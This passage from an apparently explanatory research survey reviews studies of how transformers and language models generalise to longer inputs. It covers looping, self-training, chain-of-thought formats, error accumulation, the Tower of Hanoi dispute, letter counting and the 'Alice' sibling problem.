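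The large gaps in the first two rows show that networks often reached the right answer and then changed it, or stopped before reaching it. If training always stops after the same number of loops for a given length, the answer only has to be right after that many loops. Varying the number of loops teaches the network to keep the answer stable over several loops.

With learned stopping, the copying networks were the most consistent from run to run, but they solved the fewest problems of any design when the best number of loops was known. Even the more lenient score stayed above 90 per cent only up to length 30.

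Looping is a more general remedy than place codes because the same design works to some extent on four tasks, without anyone having to specify which digits match. It allows a network to repeat a procedure, but the network does not reliably learn one in training. Berni and colleagues found no benefit from looping for counting.

### Training on the network's own answers

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, used an ordinary transformer but changed its training data. A network that has learned sums of up to 16 digits can often solve 17-digit sums. They had it answer 50,000 new 17-digit sums, added these with its answers to the training data, trained it further, and then moved on to 18 digits.

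Lee and colleagues did not check these answers against the correct ones. They kept every answer for reversed addition, but for harder tasks they discarded answers much shorter than others in the same batch, or kept only those on which several separately trained networks agreed.

| Task | Hardest problems with true answers in training | Filter | Hardest problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed addition | 16 digits | None | 100 digits |
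| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Length | About 70 digits |
| Copying | 10 digits | None | More than 120 digits |
| Multiplication with written steps | 5 digits by 5 | Length and agreement of four networks in five | 10 digits by 10 |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 moves | Agreement of three networks | 30 moves |

Filtering matters because errors feed into later rounds. In ordinary addition without a filter, accuracy collapsed after a few rounds. When multiplying five-digit numbers by six-digit numbers, the networks were right 31 per cent of the time on average, but answers that at least four of the five networks agreed on were right 93 per cent of the time. For mazes, Lee and colleagues also tried filtering with a program that checked whether each path was valid, which worked about as well as agreement among networks.

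The networks seem to learn more than a separate procedure for each length. For addition and copying, Lee and colleagues measured how many lengths beyond the training data each network could solve with more than 99 per cent accuracy, and this margin grew over the rounds. There would be no reason for it to grow if each round only added a lookup table for one more length. The networks also kept extending to longer problems even though they had memorised some of their own wrong answers.

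This method doesn't build column structure into the position codes, but it still relies on knowledge of the task, because someone has to know that more digits make a sum harder and supply the longer problems. By the time a network solves 100-digit sums, it has trained on its own answers to sums almost that long, so it progresses from 16 digits to 100 through a series of short extensions.

### Transfer to a second task

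Most of these experiments apply one remedy to several tasks separately, so they do not show whether learning one task helps with another. Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Extrapolation by Association*. They trained a network with rotary encoding on reversed addition up to 16 digits and, at the same time, on related tasks up to 32 digits. In one version, the related tasks were marking where carries occur and adding each column without carrying. In another, the related task was subtraction.

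The networks trained only on addition failed soon after 16 digits. When training included the related tasks, the best networks could add numbers of up to about 32 digits. Training on copying the first of the two numbers, also at up to 32 digits, gave no such benefit, so seeing longer inputs was not enough. In most cases, the better a network could add longer numbers, the more similarly it used its attention heads for addition and the related task.

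This is evidence that a network can share part of a procedure between tasks. But the extension usually ended where the related task's training ended, and it varied considerably with the starting weights. Chang and Bisk's helper token had a similar effect on counting.

Pretraining on ordinary text and code also seems to help. Cai and colleagues trained versions of SmolLM-360M, a small language model, saved at different points in its pretraining, on short sums and mazes. Later versions extended further on both tasks, although the model could hardly do reversed addition before this training. Lee and colleagues found that Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters extended faster than their small network, and the larger Llama did best.

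### Use in large models

The experiments with place codes used small networks trained only on artificial tasks. McLeish and colleagues noted in 2024 that most leading open models used rotary encoding. They had not tested their own place codes, Abacus Embeddings, on natural language, but they showed that adding these codes to a network with rotary encoding helped it extend addition to longer numbers. None of these studies names a large deployed model that marks place value or couples positions.

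A general-purpose model would need a position encoding that suits many tasks, but Altabaa and colleagues found that different tasks need different encodings to extend to longer inputs. Henry and colleagues warn that rotary encoding may make extension harder, while Cai and colleagues found that it helped transfer between tasks more than having no position encoding did.

Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, propose a method that does not depend on the structure of any particular task. They draw random decimal values for the positions during training, so that the values in a longer input are not new to the network. The method works with several encodings, including rotary, and improved results on both longer inputs and common-sense questions. However, the network still has to learn which digits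 belong in the same column.

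## Writing out the steps, and using programs

A chain of thought lets a network run more passes, whereas looping adds steps within a single pass. To add 7, 5, 8 and 4 in a single pass, a model must combine all four numbers within a fixed number of layers. If it instead writes the running totals 7, 12, 20 and 24, it only has to add one number to the previous total at each step. The text stores the running total, so a longer list requires more text but not a deeper network.

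Writing out the steps is harder with a row of identical items, where the model cannot track its position. In Dai and Fan's tests, reasoning did not change the median counting capacity.

### What a chain can compute and what training can teach

Theorists have proved that a transformer that writes out enough steps can simulate any Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation a program can. Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth threshold circuits. But these proofs show only that suitable weights exist. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked which computations a network could learn from short chains of steps and still carry out correctly in longer ones.

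They combined C-RASP with the idealised form of training described earlier. They proved that if the network writes with a fixed set of symbols, every yes-or-no task whose chain follows a C-RASP program is already in TC⁰. Written steps can still help with tasks inside that class, such as parity. For a task outside it, the idealised learner keeps failing at some longer test lengths, however long its training examples become. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that evaluating nested true-or-false formulas and tracking five objects through a series of swaps are outside TC⁰.

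Such a network has difficulty simulating a Turing machine because it has to copy earlier text and find the latest value written in a given cell, and C-RASP has no general program for either task.

Kraus and colleagues avoid both problems by changing what the network writes. They give every cell its own name, a signpost token, so the set of symbols grows with the input. The chain then records only changes to a cell's value. To find out whether a cell currently holds the value *v*, the network computes

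$$B(v) = I(v) + \text{In}(v) - \text{Out}(v)$$

where *I*(*v*) is 1 if the cell started with *v* and 0 otherwise, In(*v*) is the number of recorded changes to *v*, and Out(*v*) is the number of changes away from it. Suppose a cell starts at 0 and the chain records the changes 0→1, 1→0 and 0→1. Then *B*(1) = 0 + 2 − 1 = 1 and *B*(0) = 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the cell holds 1. The network gets this from counts alone, without finding the most recent change.

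With these two additions, the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine on inputs of any length. For a one-tape machine, the chain needs four tokens per step. A real model's vocabulary is limited, but so is its context window, and a window of *N* tokens needs only about *N*/2 signposts.

### Formats that extend to longer chains

Parity shows how much the format matters. For the input 0010100, a network could write E (even) or O (odd) after every digit, which gives "E E O O E E E", or it could start with E and write a new letter only when the parity changes, which gives "E O E". In the first format, the network has to find the matching digit for each letter, and the distance to that digit depends on the length of the input, a problem that long addition shares. In the second format, the network alternates between the two letters and stops when it has written one more letter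 than there are 1s, so it only has to compare two counts.

Kraus and colleagues trained six-layer networks with 25 million parameters on rows of up to 30 digits and tested them on rows of up to 60. The networks generalised parity to 60 digits with the shorter format but not with one letter per digit. Parity has no C-RASP program for a single pass, so the networks would not have generalised to the longer rows without written steps.

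Signposts also helped with longer formulas and longer series of swaps. On the swaps, they let the networks reach about 1.7 times the training length, and recording only the changes improved the results further. These figures are favourable because they come from the three best runs for each format, chosen partly by accuracy on longer inputs. When the training inputs had up to 50 swaps, only one run could handle longer series.

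The signposts also give the network part of the solution. In the formula task, they number the operations in the order the network should carry them out and list the earlier results each one needs. The network no longer has to work this out from the brackets, much as index hints spare it from matching digits in addition.

The same ideas helped pretrained models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, without further training. Kraus and colleagues showed them five worked examples with ordinary numbers as signposts. This generally improved accuracy on formulas and swaps, and the benefit tended to grow with the length of the problem. In another test, the models were given code that repeatedly assigned values to variables, and they had to give some of the final values immediately. All three models did much better when comments in the code recorded each variable's old and new value.

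### Slips and wrong rules

A long chain can fail because the model follows a wrong rule, or because it follows the right rule and occasionally slips. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and the model never repairs a mistake. A run of *n* steps then succeeds with probability $p^n$, and this probability falls to *s* after

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. Small differences in accuracy per step become very large differences in the length of task a model can complete:

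| Accuracy per step | Steps by which half of all runs have failed | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

A low score on a long task is therefore weak evidence that the model has the wrong rule. It is more informative to mark each step separately and to count a step as correct if it follows from the model's previous answer, even when that answer was wrong.

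*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models on a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives five-letter words values from −99 to 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its value and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models tested, which had 4 to 32 billion parameters, were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99 per cent per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

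Accuracy per turn also fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with prepared ones, some of them deliberately wrong. With an error-free history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the worse the models did. One mistake therefore makes the next more likely, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to continue a text in the way it has gone so far.

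Larger models were just as susceptible to errors in earlier answers, but reasoning removed the effect. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers were all wrong or all right, and their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting the earlier turns helped models without reasoning, but telling them to check their own work did not fully solve the problem.

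In a separate test, Sinha and colleagues gave all the words at once and measured the longest list a model could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written steps, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, reached no more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3, reached more than 100. The last column below applies the formula above to the results for four other reasoning models.

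| Model | Words added correctly 80% of the time | Accuracy per word, if slips were independent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The per-word accuracies are only a rough guide, because a model can add the numbers in any order or in groups. Still, GPT-5 could add more than 2,000 values, whereas in Dai and Fan's test it lost count of identical a's after 101. A model can use the words, unlike the a's, to keep track of its place.

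### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple argued that reasoning models do not develop problem-solving abilities that generalise. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, gave the models four puzzles that can be made larger without changing the rules:

- Tower of Hanoi: move *n* disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, or 1,023 for ten disks.
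- Checker Jumping: swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space. This takes at least $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves.
- River Crossing: take pairs of actors and agents across a river in a small boat, without leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to list every move, and a program checked the lists. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size. As the puzzles got larger, every reasoning model eventually solved almost none of them. Claude almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but began to fail with eight, which takes 255. As the models approached the sizes they could not solve, they began to reason at less length, although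 most were still well below their token limits. Including the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help with the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping.

Slips could explain part of this. With ten disks, Claude's first error often came at around move 100, about what one would expect if it got 99 per cent of moves right. At that rate, it would complete all 1,023 moves only about three times in 100,000 attempts, even if it was following the right rule. But it would also solve only 73 per cent of five-disk puzzles, and it actually solved nearly all of them, so its accuracy per move must have been lower on the larger puzzles.

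With twelve disks, Claude made its first error before move 50. The first 1,023 moves of the shortest twelve-disk solution are the same as the ten-disk solution, so the two extra disks should not have affected a model that followed this procedure from the start. A single early error could be chance, but if the model generally failed earlier with more disks, that would suggest it does not apply one procedure at every size.

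*BeyondBench* (2025) includes a transcript of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B without reasoning, failing a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle. After 22 correct moves, the model tried to put disk 5 on top of disk 3, which is smaller. Move 23 should have moved the smallest disk, as every odd-numbered move does in the shortest solution. The model then made 40 more moves and declared the puzzle solved at move 63, which is the minimum for six disks rather than the 127 needed for seven.

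In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the tests had mistaken limits on output for an inability to solve the puzzles. Models sometimes wrote that the pattern continued and that they would stop to avoid making the answer too long. However, the output limit cannot explain the failures. Lawsen estimated that a move takes about ten tokens, so 64,000 tokens are enough for twelve disks, and most models failed before nine. Lawsen acknowledged this in a revised version and argued instead that the models chose to stop early. Stopping early could explain unfinished lists of moves, but not illegal moves partway through a list.

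The objection to River Crossing is stronger. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a boat that holds *k* people can take everyone across only if *k* is at least four or there are at most 2*k* − 1 pairs. Shojaee and colleagues used a boat for three in the larger puzzles, so those with six or more pairs were impossible, and failing them is not evidence of a weakness in the models. But Claude also failed with three pairs and a boat for two, which can be solved in eleven moves. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web and that the models rarely saw them in training. If so, familiarity with a puzzle affects the models' success more than the length of its solution does.

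### Later models on larger puzzles

Later models can solve larger puzzles but still have limits. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six reasoning models on nine puzzles at five or more levels of difficulty. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 per cent of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro more than 70 per cent, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet began failing at much lower levels of difficulty on most puzzles. Average accuracy fell most sharply between the third and fourth levels.

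The ranking of the models changed from puzzle to puzzle. GPT-5 Pro was the best at checking whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 got through the fourth level of the Tower of Hanoi. DeepSeek V3.2 was also the only model to solve the hardest Rubik's Cube level, although it failed early on other puzzles. A model that had learned a general method for following rules would probably perform more consistently across puzzles.

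The evidence is fairly weak, however. The checking programs rejected any answer in the wrong format, and an unfinished answer counted as a collapse, so the results also mix reasoning errors with output problems. Four of the six models failed even the easiest Sudoku level, which may be due more to the format than to the puzzles themselves. Stronger models have since replaced all six.

### Solving each subproblem separately

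If a model's earlier text can mislead it, hiding that text might help. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that writes an ordinary chain of thought with a recursive model. When the recursive model reaches a subproblem, it solves it in a new, empty context called a frame and passes only the answer back. The ordinary model writes the same steps in one chain and can read all of them.

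The task was to evaluate expressions modulo ten. For "add(square(double(2)), 1)", a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, which is 6 modulo ten, and adds 1 to get 7. Both kinds of model used the same six-layer transformer and were trained on the same expressions, whose full chains had at most 595 tokens. Both were almost perfect on new expressions within that length. The table shows their accuracy on expressions with longer chains.

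| Length of chain, relative to the longest in training | Recursive model | Ordinary chain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1.25 times | 99.3% | 79.0% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 99.6% | 14.2% |
| 2 to 2.5 times | 98.6% | 10.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 92.4% | 10.1% |
| More than 5 times | 76.4% | 9.7% |

The answer is one of ten digits, so by twice the training length the ordinary model did little better than guessing. The comparison favours the recursive model in one respect, because its frames mostly stay short as the calculation gets longer, whereas the ordinary model has to read a text longer than any in its training. The recursive model's accuracy fell only at the greatest lengths, where some frames were longer than those it had trained on.

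In a second experiment, Yang, Li and colleagues tested for shortcuts by building training sets in which some feature of the full chain always matched the answer, then breaking that link in the test. In one set, a value returned deep inside the calculation equalled the final answer. The ordinary model was perfect on problems like those in training but scored 7 per cent on the test, where it gave the misleading value in 93 per cent of cases. The recursive model, which had no access to that value when it computed the final answer, scored 87 per cent. In another set, the answer depended on whether its position in the chain was even or odd. The ordinary model scored 10 per cent on that test and the recursive model almost 100.

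Yang, Li and colleagues explain these results with a theory in which a learner picks the shortest rule that fits its training examples. If the true rule takes *k* bits to describe, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the learner's error on new examples of the same kind is at most

$$\frac{k \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}$$

after *n* examples. An ordinary chain-of-thought model can imitate the recursive one with a description only a constant factor longer, so it needs at most a few times as many examples to get the same guarantee. But the bound applies only to examples of the same kind. If training contains only strings of up to four digits, for instance, it can be shorter to memorise that 01 and 0011 are the correct ones than to describe the rule "some 0s followed by equally many 1s". A model that can read the whole chain has more such shortcuts available.

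This is good evidence that limiting what a model can read helps it reuse a procedure in longer calculations. But the theory guarantees correct answers only for subproblems that occurred in training. The training data also showed how to divide each problem, so the experiments do not test whether a model could find a good way to do this by itself.

### Tasks where written steps hurt

Written steps can also make a model worse at longer problems. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) trained language models to decide whether statements in propositional logic are true. Some models wrote a proof first, while others answered immediately. The models trained on statements with proofs up to the median length for their group, and were tested on statements with longer proofs.

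The title compares tasks to loaves of bread. A "boule" is a broad, shallow task, with many different statements but relatively short proofs. Models that wrote proofs generally did better on boules than models that answered immediately. A "baguette" is a narrow, deep task, with fewer kinds of statement and, in the deepest group, very long proofs. Answering immediately worked better on baguettes, by as much as 50 percentage points for a model with 7 billion parameters.

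The deepest group used versions of the pigeonhole principle, which holds that if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons must share a hole. Formal proofs of such statements can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. Models that wrote proofs often didn't finish them and so gave no answer, although they made fewer ordinary errors. Another narrow group only required checking whether one statement appeared in a list, which a model can do without writing out steps.

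Tong and colleagues found a similar trade-off in one-layer transformers that had to decide whether one symbol leads to another along a chain, with the symbols arranged in several separate branches. At longer distances, the accuracy of networks that answered immediately fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square of the number of branches. Networks that first listed the symbols in a branch remained accurate. But doubling a network's width let it handle branches twice as long when it answered immediately, and only about 1.4 times as long when it wrote out the steps. As the written list grew, the relevant symbol stood out less in the average that attention computes.

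A model that immediately answers true or false can be right for the wrong reason, so the better scores on deep tasks do not show that those models had learned more of the logic. Correct answers did not guarantee valid proofs either. The models learned from fixed proofs, whereas current reasoning models learn which steps to write through trial and error, and may learn to keep them short.

Others doubt more generally that written reasoning carries over to new cases. Zhao and colleagues ask in the title of a 2025 paper whether chain-of-thought reasoning is "a mirage", and Tong and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that reasoning models perform poorly when inputs differ from their training data. The experiments above suggest that whether written reasoning carries over depends on the format of the steps and the structure of the task. Some chains extend to twice the training length or more,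 while others fail soon after passing the training length.

### Leaving the steps to a program

A model can avoid the long chain by writing a program. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a function that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. Nearly all the programs were correct. The models needed fewer than 5,000 tokens, whereas listing the 32,767 moves would take about 330,000. Adding a disk doubles the length of the list but leaves the program unchanged, so the risk of a mistake no longer grows with the number of disks.

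A correct program contains a general rule that a computer can apply at any size. In that sense, a model that can write the program has the rule, even if it cannot carry out a thousand steps itself. But Lawsen ran only a few trials. The Tower of Hanoi is also a standard programming exercise, so the models may have recalled a familiar program, and the result shows less about whether they could work out the rule for an unfamiliar puzzle.

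Lawsen also asked for a program, as Hou and colleagues did when they had GPT-5 write programs for counting, so neither test shows how often a model would write one without being asked. Hou and colleagues found that models often do not count step by step unless told to, even when they can, and the same could be true of writing programs.

A model can still make mistakes when it uses a program. It may miscopy a long input into the program, as Gemini and Claude did with long rows of a's. Some tasks also include steps that are hard to write as code. Sinha and colleagues give the example of choosing a flight, where a model has to weigh price and travel time against airline reviews and a traveller's preferences. Tools can handle parts of this, but the model still has to call the right tool at each step and use the result correctly, and it can make mistakes in doing either over a long task.

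## Familiar questions with altered details

The Tower of Hanoi is such a common exercise that a language model may write a correct program for it from memory. A correct answer to any other well-known question may also come from memory. Researchers can test for this by changing details that should make no difference to a general method.

The best-known example is the question of how many r's are in "strawberry". In 2024, most language models answered two. According to *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024), GPT-4 and GPT-4o gave the right answer, three, if the user first had them list the letters in order. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, answered correctly without this step but took about 22 seconds.

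### Letters inside tokens

GPT-4 splits "strawberry" into three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry". The network receives one vector for each, and the input doesn't show that "berry" contains two r's. The split changes if the word has capital letters, or a space or bracket before it. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) gives a short list of such variants that uses 22 different tokens, so a model has to learn the same spelling many times.

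Exact counting is still possible. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that the count for a word is the sum of the counts for its tokens:

$$\#_r(\text{strawberry}) = \#_r(\text{str}) + \#_r(\text{aw}) + \#_r(\text{berry}) = 1 + 0 + 2 = 3$$

The vocabulary is finite, so a model could count the letters in a word by storing how often each letter occurs in each token and adding up the results. The model has to memorise the spellings of its tokens, but the addition works for any word, including one that nobody has written before.

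Models learn these spellings slowly, because people rarely write about the letters in a word. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on 19 tasks, such as removing a letter or reversing a word, with vocabularies of invented words. The ability to handle letters appeared suddenly and late in training, and later still when the vocabulary was larger. It appeared earlier when the researchers added a small module that let each token attend to its own letters. None of the tasks involved counting, so these results only concern how models learn spellings.

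Large models learn to spell. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) finds that they reconstruct a token's letters in their middle and later layers. But a model that has the letters can still give the wrong count. Datta and colleagues found correct letter counts inside models that answered wrongly.

Rabe, Clymo and Dong supplied the spelling by adding information about each token's letters to its vector. They trained two versions of a network with about 800 million parameters on the same text, one with this information and one without. The ordinary version answered two for "strawberry", while the version with spellings answered three. On 2,450 questions about letters in other words, adding the spellings raised accuracy from 12.6 to 27.4 per cent. The lack of spelling information was evidently part of the problem, but the version with spellings still got nearly three quarters of the answers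 wrong.

### Whether tokens or repeated letters cause the errors

Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, asked eight models to count how many times each letter appeared in each of 10,000 words, and marked a word as failed if any count was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17 per cent of the words, and most of the other models failed on more than half. Failure rates were almost the same for common and rare words, which is surprising if models recall letter counts as facts about familiar words.

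The models rarely reported letters that were not in the word, and they usually recognised a letter that occurred once. Errors rose sharply for letters that occurred twice or more, and most of those answers were too low. The error rate was similar whether the two copies of a letter were in the same token or in different ones. Fu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is counting, not tokenisation. They also suggest that models may favour answers of zero and one because those are right for most letters in most words. Such a shortcut would fail for the three r's in "strawberry".

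Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, found a similar result with seven models and a much larger set of questions, built from 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly 89 per cent of the time, and the average across models was 77 per cent. Getting a question right had an average correlation of −0.31 with the true count, −0.21 with the length of the word and only −0.05 with the number of tokens. Finding a letter's position was harder, with models averaging 44 per cent for its first occurrence and 32 per cent for its last. Tokens did matter for this task, as accuracy fell when the letter was inside a longer token.

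An earlier experiment seems to contradict both studies. In *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, Zhang, Cao and You (2024) gave GPT-4o mini random strings of a's and b's. In one format the letters ran together, so two to four of them usually shared a token. In another, quotation marks and commas made each letter a separate token. The table gives the percentage of correct counts of the letter a.

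| Format | 10–20 letters, immediate answer | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, immediate answer | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters run together | 30.1 | 45.7 | 6.4 | 2.0 |
| One token per letter | 50.7 | 96.8 | 7.9 | 56.1 |

Separating the letters helped a lot when the model wrote out its steps, but much less when it answered immediately. Going through a string letter by letter is little use if the model cannot identify the letters.

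The two sets of results are compatible. Fu and colleagues and Uzan and Pinter compared ordinary words, nearly all of which have most of their letters inside longer tokens. Letters are about as hidden in a three-token word as in a two-token word, so comparing words by their number of tokens reveals little about what would happen if every letter were visible. The strings of a's and b's also required counts far higher than the two or three in most English words. Uzan and Pinter object that adding separators makes the text longer and less like the text a model trained on. The same objection applies to the change of separator in Dai and Fan's rows, but that unusual format made the model more accurate.

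### From the famous word to other words

By November 2025, the leading chatbots gave the right number of r's in "strawberry". Their answers for other words, including made-up ones, should also have improved if the models had become better at handling letters in general, but would have improved little if developers had fixed only this question.

Rabe and colleagues found that then-current versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini gave wrong answers when the famous question was changed to use misspelled or invented words. An extra r in "strawberry" plus a stray parenthesis was enough to make Gemini answer wrongly. Such misspellings are a good test because a model that has only memorised the answer "three" will get a word with four r's wrong. But these were a few successes from informal attempts to trip the models up, so they don't show how common the failures were.

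Rabe and colleagues also argue that companies trained recent models to answer the "strawberry" question. They cite screenshots of chats from January 2026, but a chat cannot show how a model learned an answer. Newer models' training data would also have included the question in ordinary web text, since people had been discussing it for more than a year. Even the prompt that Fu and colleagues used for all 10,000 words gave the letter counts of "strawberry" as its example.

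*SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) provides better evidence for a general improvement, at least in models that reason before they answer. It tested nine models on practical tasks that depend on single characters, such as turning a text into a log of keystrokes and working out the final text from such a log.

| Model | Text to keystrokes | Keystrokes to text | Average tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
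| GPT-4 | 90% | 0% | 22 |
| GPT-5 | 99% | 100% | 1,011 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86% | 0% | 21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 94% | 2,102 |

The reasoning models, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, broke words into letters before working on them. This method would correct the "strawberry" error even if no one had targeted it, and it works for words the model has never seen. But it takes more computation and depends on how much reasoning the user allows. When Hou, Hu and Zhang lowered the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o4-mini from high to low, the model's accuracy at restoring text with substituted characters fell from 47 to 20 per cent.

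Random strings are a stricter test of memorisation, because almost none of them can have appeared in training. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) gave eight open-weight models English words and random strings of the same lengths. The five main tasks included counting the characters in a string and deciding whether it reads the same backwards. Across these tasks and a sixth with longer texts, English and random text differed clearly in 25 of 197 comparisons, and random text was easier in 23 of those 25.

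Larni and colleagues attribute this to tokens. The average token covered 3.2 characters of an English word but only 1.9 of a random string, so each token in a random string hid fewer characters. When models gave the length of an English word without reasoning first, accuracy fell from 98 per cent for words of one token to 46 per cent for words of six or more. Words with more tokens are also longer, so length may explain some of this fall. The near-perfect score for single tokens may come from remembered lengths. Since models cannot have remembered the lengths of random strings, their good performance on these suggests that they add up the lengths of their tokens by a method that works for unfamiliar text.

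That method did not extend to long texts. In the sixth task, the models had to copy the text between two character positions in a document of 200 to 500 words. With four worked examples, the best model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, answered 6.75 per cent of cases correctly. Reasoning did not always help with short strings either. With four examples in the prompt, it lowered Qwen3.6 27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95 to 89 per cent.

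### Four reasons for failing an altered question

Altering a question about letters can make it harder just because the text is split into different tokens. Word problems allow other tests, but a wrong answer still has several possible explanations.

| Explanation | Expected result | Useful control |
|---|---|---|
| The model saw the original question in training | High scores on the published version and low scores on new ones of equal difficulty | Versions written after the model's release |
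| The model answers inconsistently | Repeating one version changes the result as much as switching versions does | Many attempts at every version |
| The altered text is harder to read | The model also struggles when it only has to decode the text | The same change without the difficult problem, or the reverse |
| The model has no general method | It handles each part of the problem but not the whole | Separate questions for the separate parts |

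More than one explanation can be true at once. A model may have memorised one version of a question and also lack a general method, in which case its correct answers to that version would hide the fact that it has no such method.

### The sisters of Alice's brother

Suppose Alice has three brothers and six sisters. How many sisters does her brother have? He has seven, Alice's six sisters and Alice herself. With *N* brothers and *M* sisters, the answer is *M* + 1, regardless of *N*. A model that repeats the number of sisters in the question will give an answer that is one too low.

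Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, posed this problem with four pairs of numbers, none above seven. They kept the wording the same and the arithmetic trivial. They used several kinds of prompt, including one that encouraged careful thinking, and asked each version at least 30 times.

GPT-4o was right 59 per cent of the time on average, Claude 3 Opus 51 per cent and GPT-4 48 per cent. Most other models stayed below 40 per cent, and some never gave a correct answer. The averages conceal the more interesting result, which is that GPT-4 was almost always wrong with one pair of numbers and almost always right with another. Chance cannot explain this. In 60 attempts, the standard error of a success rate *p* is

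$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{60}}$$

which is never more than 6.5 percentage points.

To find out which part of the problem was difficult, Nezhurina and colleagues kept the opening sentence and changed the question:

| Question | Answer | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | *N* | Understand that sisters share their brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | *N* + *M* | Add the two numbers |
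| How many girls are there in total? | *M* + 1 | Count Alice as a girl and add one |

Models that had failed the original problem did well on all three controls, and the large swings in accuracy between pairs of numbers mostly disappeared. The last control is the most informative because its answer is the same as in the original. The models could read the sentence, recognise that Alice is a girl and add one to the number of sisters, but they did not reliably do so when the question was about her brother's sisters. This rules out difficult text and arithmetic as the main causes, leaving a failure to work out how the parts of the problem relate.

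The results do not show why the numbers mattered. A model with no method for the problem should fail with every pair of numbers, while one with a general method should always succeed. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus sometimes reasoned correctly from start to finish, so they apparently had a suitable method but used it only with some numbers. Four pairs are too few to identify what those numbers have in common, and Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their versions of the problem lack diversity.

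### Training on the published version

Nezhurina and colleagues made the Alice problem public in May 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The new model was nearly always right on the original problem, with all four pairs of numbers, and on a version that replaced Alice with Bob. It did much worse on a version that was not yet public and mentioned both Alice and Bob, although the answer was still *M* + 1.

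Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem was in the training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the original problem, mixed with ordinary instructions. Its accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 per cent on most versions of the original. It also did well when Bob replaced Alice, but still failed on the version with both names.

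The experiment shows that training on one problem can produce a skill that covers new names but not a slightly different family description. It does not prove that Claude learned the answer this way. The problem was published only a month before the model was released, so it would have had to enter late in training. A model could also do better on the original for some other reason, since equivalent problems can differ in how easy they are to understand.

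### Reasoning models on the Alice problem

Nezhurina and colleagues tested reasoning models on newer versions of the problem instead of the published ones. One of these, the "friends" version, replaces brothers and sisters with male and female friends and uses six pairs of numbers. The next table compares accuracy on this version with accuracy on problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong school students.

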